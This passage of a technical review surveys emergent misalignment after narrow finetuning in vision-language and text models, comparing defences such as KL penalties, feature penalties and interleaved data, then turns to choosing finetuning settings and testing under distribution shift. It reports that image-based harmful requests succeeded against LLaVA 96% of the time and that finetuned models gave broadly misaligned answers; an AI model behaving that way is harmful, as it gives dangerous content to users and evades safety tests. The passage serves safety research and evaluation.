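At layer 20, a strength of α = 1.7 gave the best score, 50.4. The same strength at layer 25 left the score at 69.1, probably because it made the answers less coherent.

Gulati and Raval suggest that misalignment occupies few dimensions, because ten directions account for 60% to 70% of the variation in the finetuned model's internal states. But these states also encode the topic and wording of an answer. To support the claim, they would need to analyse how the states differ from the original model's, or show that the original model's states vary in more directions.

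### Text-only and image-based safety tests

At rank 8, Gemma3-4B showed almost no misalignment on the text-only test but scored 39.1 on the image test. Even if the rank-8 image figure is wrong, the gap between the text and image scores at rank 128 is nearly 30 points. Gulati and Raval conclude that text-only tests can seriously underestimate the damage.

However, the two scores do not measure quite the same thing, because the judge is also told to count a misdescribed image as misalignment. In one example, the finetuned model described a skydiving scene unrelated to the picture, and the judge scored the answer 95. Some of the difference could therefore come from lost visual accuracy. A control model finetuned on the same photographs with harmless answers would help separate this loss from misalignment.

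The finetuning examples also always included an image, so the image test was closer in form to the training data. Finetuning on text alone might shrink the gap or reverse it. In the audio experiments, training on speech increased harmful responses to spoken requests more than training on text did in one model, but less in another.

LLaVA's results support the same conclusion as Gemma's and do not depend on a judge's view of image accuracy. The original LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 75.5% of harmful text requests in XSTest, but 96% of the image attacks succeeded. The two tests used different requests, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the image. A developer who looked only at the text result would still have seriously overestimated the model's safety.

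Such a gap is plausible because multimodal models inherit much of their safety behaviour from a text model. *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that safety on images comes from this transfer, and that models sometimes respond to safety-related wording while ignoring the image. When the harmful part of a request is in the image, the text may give the model little reason to refuse.

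### KL penalties, feature penalties and interleaved data

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, directly compared regularisation with mixing in other data, but only in text models. They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on four harmful datasets of 5,400 training examples each, one of insecure code and three of subtly bad legal, medical and security advice.

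The KL penalty, with strength λ, is static self-distillation on the finetuning data, with the original model as the teacher. Switching off the LoRA weights recovers the original model, so the method needs an extra forward pass but no second copy in memory. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the two models on this data predicts forgetting, which is a reason to expect the penalty to help.

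The feature penalty, LDIFS, replaces the divergence with the squared distance between the two models' internal states in every fifth layer. Interleaving adds harmless requests, each with an ordinary helpful answer, throughout the training data and does not change the loss. In the main comparison, these examples equalled 5% of the finetuning set.

Kaczér and colleagues also chose the added examples more carefully. They trained misaligned models on the other three harmful datasets and scored each candidate example by

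(L_mis − L_orig) / (L_orig + ε),

where L_mis is the misaligned models' average loss on the answer, L_orig is the original model's loss, and ε is a small constant that prevents answers with very low losses from dominating. If the original model has a loss of 1.0 on an answer and the misaligned models average 1.5, the score is about 0.5. An answer that both predict equally well scores zero and does little to pull the model away from misalignment. Many top-scoring answers were refusals. Kaczér and colleagues removed these because they made the finetuned model's answers to ordinary questions less coherent.

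To measure emergent misalignment, they asked the models 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the training subjects and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers. The table shows percentages averaged over the four datasets. The last column shows the percentage of harmful answers within the trained subject, where a high figure means that the model learned the behaviour in its training data.

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained subject |
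|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Feature penalty, λ = 1 | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Interleaving, answers by the original model | 2.4 | 12.9 | 37.2 |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

The KL penalty and interleaving both removed about nine-tenths of the emergent misalignment. The KL penalty also made incoherent answers rare, but it roughly halved how much of the trained behaviour the model learned. Interleaving left that learning intact. Interleaving selected examples gave the lowest misalignment, although each figure comes from a single run. The row for the original model's own answers uses the detailed results for 5% added data, because the paper's main comparison appears to list the 20% results.

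No strength of the KL penalty avoided the trade-off between learning the narrow behaviour and preventing broader misalignment. With λ = 0.03, the model learned the narrow behaviour almost fully, but 10.7% of its general answers were misaligned. With λ = 0.3, misalignment almost disappeared, but the model no longer learned most of the narrow behaviour.

The LDIFS feature penalty had little effect at any λ from 0.01 to 1. This suggests that the penalty was too weak to constrain the model, not that feature penalties cannot work. Dalal and colleagues improved robot policies with a penalty on features in every layer, though they measured task success rather than safety behaviour. A stronger LDIFS penalty would be needed to test whether feature penalties work against misalignment.

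Developers do not want a model to learn harmful advice, so Kaczér and colleagues also measured learning on three harmless tasks. The first swapped the meanings of plus and times, and the second asked questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The third used reinforcement learning to train a smaller Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Swapped operators | Faroese questions | Mathematics with RL |
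|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.3 |
| Finetuning without a defence | 30.0 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 0.0 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| Feature penalty | 29.4 | 39.5 | no figure |
| Interleaving, random examples | 28.5 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 36.1 | 40.3 | no figure |

The KL penalty prevented the model from learning the swapped operators, where the right answer contradicts what the original model confidently predicts. It did not hurt performance on Faroese, which was also new to the model but did not require it to reverse a rule it had already learned. A medical or robotics task may resemble either case.

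The failure on swapped operators is more extreme than we would expect from the loss. If the original model is almost certain of the old answer and λ is 0.1, the combined loss is lowest when the finetuned model gives the new answer a probability of about 0.9, so the model should have learned the task eventually. The penalty may have slowed learning too much for a single pass through the data, or the training code may have weighted it more heavily than the formula does.

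Two other defences introduce the bad trait during training so that the weights need not learn it. One adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal state, and the other instructs the model to be malicious. The added direction reduced emergent misalignment by 96.6% on average, but in reinforcement learning it left mathematics accuracy at 66.0% or lower. The malicious instruction allowed the model to learn mathematics but was much less protective in the 7-billion-parameter model.

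The ranking also depended on model size. In Qwen2.5-32B, misaligned answers averaged 30.3% without a defence, 2.8% with the KL penalty and 4.5% with 5% selected data. Raising the share of selected data to 50% reduced the average to 0.3% but lengthened training. Interleaving otherwise adds little computation beyond scoring the candidate examples once.

None of these tests measured how often models refuse harmful requests, so they don't show whether the same 5% of helpful answers would stop harmless finetuning from eroding refusals. The data that restored refusals in the LLaVA experiments included examples of refusals, which Kaczér and colleagues had filtered out of their own data.

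No published work appears to replicate this comparison in a multimodal model, and the gap between text and image tests makes it risky to assume the same results. Interleaving text examples might protect answers to text but not answers about images. A KL penalty could leave a similar gap, as it did in Janus-Pro, because it constrains the model only on the inputs and outputs for which it is computed during training. To replicate the comparison, researchers could finetune Gemma3-4B on the face dataset with each defence, interleave text-only examples in some runs and image examples in others, and score every model on both text and image questions.

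## Choosing settings and testing when deployment inputs are unknown

Every remedy has a strength that the developer must choose, such as the λ of a KL penalty, the α of a weight average or the share of other data in a mixture. Ideally, developers would test each setting on the inputs the model will receive in use, but they usually don't have those inputs, so most keep the setting that scores best on held-out finetuning data. This favours in-distribution accuracy, which can rise while robustness falls.

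*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method for generalising to new kinds of data is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings. It compares methods on seven datasets under the same selection rules and finds that carefully tuned ordinary training does as well as the specialised methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) likewise compares nine multimodal methods under fixed rules for data splits, settings and model selection.

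### Small changes in settings

Wortsman and colleagues finetuned CLIP on ImageNet for ten epochs, once with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and once with 3 × 10⁻⁶. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points under distribution shift. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ improved ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but lowered accuracy under shift by 8, so choosing the rate by ImageNet accuracy could make the model less robust.

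Even with newer methods, settings that barely change accuracy on ImageNet can change accuracy on shifted test sets by several points. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) regularises CLIP with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each image using a few active features from a large dictionary. Changing the number of active features and the dictionary size moved ImageNet accuracy only between 81.6% and 82.9%, but accuracy ranged from 46.3% to 52.6% on ImageNet-A and from 72.0% to 78.5% on ImageNet-R. Not every method is this sensitive. Huang and colleagues found that DiGraP's accuracy on DomainNet hardly changed over a wide range of its main setting.

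The choice of checkpoint can matter too. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tracked text-only models on several shifted test sets during finetuning. Scores often oscillated for OPT, an older model family, but were relatively stable for OLMo2. With a model like OPT, a single good score under shift may just reflect which checkpoint happened to be tested.

Wortsman and colleagues recommend a default of α = 0.5 for weight averaging when nothing is known about the deployment data. For their large CLIP model, using the test results to choose the best α improved mean accuracy under shift by only 0.5 points over this default. The same default did badly in PaliGemma, but an ordinary validation set would have shown this.

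DaWin, a method that Asadollahzadeh and colleagues describe, chooses α separately for each input using the entropy of the predictions, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one answer. This requires no labelled deployment data, but it depends on confident predictions being more likely to be correct. Finetuning can make CLIP overconfident under shift, so the finetuned model could be wrong and still receive a large weight.

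### When ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy

The largest study of this question gives ID accuracy more credit. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, finetuned more than 31,000 image classifiers and tested them on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. They used nine network architectures and varied the learning rate, the number of epochs, the image augmentation and the amount of data. Earlier work had suggested that OOD accuracy rises in a straight line with ID accuracy. They found that relationship on only some of the pairs:

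- On DomainNet, models that were better at classifying clip art were also better at classifying sketches.
- Models finetuned on sketches from PACS, another collection of images in several styles, had nearly equal ID accuracy but very different accuracy on photographs.
- Models finetuned on infographics did badly on quick drawings, however accurate they were on infographics.
- For wildlife photographs, accuracy at one camera location had no clear relation to accuracy at another.

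No pair showed a downward trend. Averaged over the tasks, ID accuracy was also the best predictor of OOD accuracy that a developer could compute from a single dataset. Wenzel and colleagues therefore recommend maximising ID accuracy.

That advice conflicts with the learning-rate results for CLIP, but the two studies varied different things. Wenzel and colleagues compared nine architectures, and a stronger network tends to do better on both ID and OOD data. They had also narrowed the learning rates and epochs to four combinations, including the best performers, which probably removed many harmful settings. Their networks were pretrained on ImageNet or its larger version, so they may have had less robustness to lose than CLIP. ID accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing between networks, but a poor one for deciding how hard to finetune a CLIP model.

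A later study, *CNS-Bench* (2025), supports the part about choosing networks. It tested image classifiers on disturbances of gradually increasing strength and again found that ID and OOD accuracy were correlated. Larger models did better under shift, but their higher ID accuracy explained the improvement. After correcting for ID accuracy, the correlation between model size and OOD accuracy in one model family was −0.36.

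Wenzel and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on other shifted datasets predicted its OOD accuracy better than its ID accuracy did. For each OOD dataset, they averaged the model's performance on the remaining OOD datasets for the same task, and this average was the most reliable basis for selection that they tested. A hospital that plans to use its model in unfamiliar clinics could choose λ using scans from one outside clinic and keep scans from another for the final test.

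Artificially corrupted images were a poor substitute for OOD test data. Accuracy on blurred or noisy copies of the ID images correlated with OOD accuracy, but once ID accuracy was known, it added little to predictions of OOD accuracy, and robustness to adversarial attacks added almost nothing.

### FRAMES-VQA

For a multimodal language model, the question can change as well as the image. Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) assembled ten existing datasets of questions about images to test finetuning methods under both kinds of change in *FRAMES-VQA*. They finetuned PaliGemma with LoRA on VQAv2 and tested it on the other nine. They class six of these as near, because most resemble or derive from VQAv2, and three as far, because both their images and their questions come from other sources. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after direct finetuning.

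| Test set | What differs from VQAv2 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (ID) | Nothing | 54.4 | 86.3 |
| IV-VQA (near) | Image: an irrelevant object is missing | 64.0 | 94.4 |
| CV-VQA (near) | Image: a relevant object is missing, so the answer changes | 44.7 | 69.4 |
| VQA-Rephrasings (near) | Question: new wording | 50.1 | 78.9 |
| VQA-CP (near) | Answer: different patterns of common answers | 54.3 | 86.2 |
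| VQA-CE (near) | Image and question: shortcuts give the wrong answer | 30.7 | 71.7 |
| AdVQA (near) | Questions that people wrote to defeat a model | 30.5 | 49.8 |
| TextVQA (far) | Questions about text in images | 14.9 | 42.1 |
| VizWiz (far) | Users' own photographs, often of poor quality | 16.8 | 22.9 |
| OK-VQA (far) | Questions that need outside knowledge | 28.6 | 48.3 |

Some of these sets do not test a shift that makes the task harder. PaliGemma scored higher on IV-VQA than on VQAv2, both before and after finetuning. On VQA-CP, every finetuning method scored within half a point of its VQAv2 result. VQA-CP consists of existing questions rearranged so that the common answers differ between its training and test parts, but that difference disappears when a model trains on VQAv2 instead.

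The researchers also measured how far each test set lies from the finetuning data. They ran the model on the VQAv2 training examples and averaged its final-layer vectors for each example into one embedding z. From these embeddings they computed the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a test example is

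√( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ),

and the score of a test set is the average over its examples.

Mahalanobis distance, unlike ordinary distance, accounts for how much the training data vary in each direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have means of zero and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance. Their Mahalanobis distances are √(4/4) = 1 and √(4/0.25) = 4, because a value of 2 is common for the first feature and very rare for the second.

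Masking the question gives a distance for the image alone, and masking the image gives one for the question. After direct finetuning, accuracy across the datasets correlated with image distance at −0.74, with question distance at −0.63 and with the distance of both together at −0.78. A developer could compute these distances for unlabelled deployment inputs to get a warning of low accuracy, though only a rough one, since the correlations rest on about ten datasets. CV-VQA had the lowest distance scores, yet accuracy on it was 17 points lower than on VQAv2.

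Among the examples furthest from the training data, 46% paired an unusual question with an ordinary image, and only 10% an unusual image with an ordinary question. These shares depend on the cutoffs for "unusual", which differed between images and questions.

Chen, Gu and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to text when they corrupted inputs artificially in *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2023). At the highest severity, a fully finetuned model kept 85% of its VQAv2 accuracy on corrupted images and 74% on corrupted questions. Image and text corruptions have no common scale of severity, so part of this difference may be because the questions were corrupted more severely. None of the 11 finetuning methods they tested was best on every task and corruption, and more finetuning data sometimes made a model less robust.

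### How the methods ranked on near and far shifts

*FRAMES-VQA* includes SPD, a method that pulls a layer back towards its pretrained weights only when the next training step would partly undo the layer's movement so far. The researchers chose settings by accuracy on the VQAv2 validation set. The table gives percentage accuracy on VQAv2, followed by the near and far averages. The last two columns come from experiments with a tenth of the data.

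| Method | PaliGemma, LoRA | PaliGemma, all weights | LLaVA-7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 54.4 / 45.7 / 20.1 | 54.4 / 45.7 / 20.1 | 3.3 / 3.4 / 0.7 |
| Direct finetuning | 86.3 / 75.1 / 37.8 | 95.8 / 60.7 / 26.6 | 72.5 / 60.1 / 28.7 |
| Linear probing | 78.2 / 67.4 / 30.2 | 86.8 / 59.6 / 24.2 | no figure |
| LP-FT | 86.0 / 73.4 / 31.2 | 94.4 / 57.1 / 21.0 | 53.0 / 28.6 / 7.6 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 71.4 / 63.3 / 33.9 | no figure | 60.5 / 43.3 / 9.1 |
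| FTP | 81.8 / 72.3 / 42.0 | 95.4 / 64.3 / 32.6 | 68.0 / 58.5 / 26.2 |
| SPD | 87.4 / 75.9 / 38.9 | 95.8 / 63.9 / 32.5 | 73.6 / 62.0 / 30.0 |

In the main experiment, SPD was best on VQAv2 and the near sets, and FTP was best on the far sets. A developer who chose by validation accuracy would have rejected FTP because it fitted VQAv2 poorly even at its weakest setting. The ranking also depends on the model. With LLaVA, FTP did worse than direct finetuning on both near and far sets, and SPD was best throughout. LP-FT, which did well with CLIP classifiers, did worse than direct finetuning on all three measures of performance under shift.

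SPD beat direct finetuning by about a point in the main experiment. DiGraP got nearly identical results in the same test, although its rule for restraining a layer is almost the opposite. The exact rule may therefore matter less than applying some mild restraint.

When all of PaliGemma's weights were trainable, direct finetuning and SPD differed by 0.04 points on VQAv2 but by an average of 4.1 points across the nine shifted sets. This resembles the learning-rate result for CLIP, but these VQAv2 figures are doubtful. Full finetuning on a tenth of the data scored almost ten points higher on VQAv2 than LoRA training on all of it, but 14 points lower on the near sets. Overlap between the training and validation samples could explain this.

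LLaVA's score of 3.3% before finetuning is also unlikely to reflect how well it could interpret images. The scoring compares each answer with short answers from ten people and gives full credit if it matches at least three of them, so a correct answer written as a full sentence scores zero. Some of the improvement from finetuning, on shifted sets as well as on VQAv2, must therefore come from learning to answer briefly.

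### Test sets that resemble the pretraining data

A test set can lie outside the finetuning data and still resemble the pretraining data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalization requires an unseen test domain but does not address pretrained weights. For example, ImageNet contains few sketches, but the web has many. If CLIP learned from sketches during pretraining, its accuracy on ImageNet Sketch does not show that it can handle an unfamiliar style.

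Near-copies of the test images do not explain CLIP's results. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed training images that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's images are. Models trained on the remaining images performed almost as well as those trained on the full set.

However, removing near-copies leaves other images in the same style. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled thousands of images by hand and trained classifiers to separate natural images from renditions such as paintings and sketches. They applied the classifiers to LAION-200M, a web collection of about 200 million images. At least 7.9% of these images, or 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the dataset from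 the earlier study.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images alone, and it did much worse on renditions. The classifier that selected these images was 98% precise on validation data, so about a million of them may not have been natural. Any renditions among them would have helped the model on these tests, so a perfectly clean dataset should show at least as large a drop. The researchers conclude that much of CLIP's apparent generalisation to renditions comes from training on them. This refines the finding of *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. The varied training images were useful partly because they included the styles in the tests.

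The objection changes what the scores mean, but it does not make the losses from finetuning less real. A drop on ImageNet-R after finetuning shows that the model has lost coverage that pretraining supplied, and its users lose that coverage whether or not anyone calls the images OOD. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, studied this loss directly. They took eight shifted versions of ImageNet, finetuned a model on one and tested it on the other seven, then repeated this for each of the eight. If A_j is accuracy on set j, the score for finetuning on set i is

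(1/7) Σ over j ≠ i of (A_j after finetuning − A_j before).

Before this finetuning, a ViT-B/16 pretrained on LAION-2B, a web collection of about two billion images, averaged 61.5% accuracy on the eight sets. The same architecture trained only on ImageNet averaged 42.7%. But models pretrained on the largest web collections lost more accuracy in finetuning and ended with lower accuracy than models pretrained on smaller datasets. The collapse appeared in models pretrained on 400 million LAION images but not in those pretrained on 100 million. Direct finetuning raised the ImageNet model's accuracy on the other sets by an average of 1.3 points.

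The best remedy also depended on pretraining. Averaging the weights of the pretrained model and three finetuned versions worked best for the ImageNet model, gaining 3.9 points, but linear probing worked best for the LAION-2B model. A developer who switches to a different pretrained model may therefore need to test settings again, even if the finetuning data stay the same.

Keeping a model near its pretrained state can preserve only what it learned in pretraining. For inputs that web data barely covered, such as images from a new kind of medical scanner, a developer needs relevant training data and a separate test. Web-scale models still have such gaps. In *OODBench* (2026), every large vision-language model tested scored much lower on hard OOD items than on ID items. *LAION-C* (2025) provides a shifted test set designed for models trained on web-scale data.

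### What to test before deployment

A developer needs shifted inputs for the target task from at least two sources, one for choosing settings and another for the final test. With a multimodal language model, the questions should vary as well as the images. Some tests should replace the image with a blank one, as Chen, Gu and colleagues did, to check whether the model answers from the question alone. Many of the remedies differ by only one or two points, which is too little for a small test set to detect. At 80% accuracy, a score from 400 images has a margin of error of about 4 points.

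The test should also include tasks the model was not finetuned on. When Han and colleagues finetuned CLIP on ImageNet, testing only on shifted images would have missed most of the damage. The pretrained model should be run on the same tests for comparison, and the scoring should distinguish lost ability from answers in the wrong format.

*FRAMES-VQA* measures only accuracy, so safety needs separate tests. These should put harmful requests in images as well as in text, because text-only tests missed much of the damage in Gemma3-4B. They should also include harmless requests about images, to catch a model that refuses too much. If a model gives no harmful answers to 100 requests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be about 3%.

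Calibration needs to be tested separately under shift, because it transferred worst from ID to OOD data of the measures that Wenzel and colleagues compared. Calibration on corrupted images predicted calibration on natural shifts significantly better than calibration on clean ID images did, although real shifted data were better still. A developer with no shifted data can at least blur or darken the validation images and check whether the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy.
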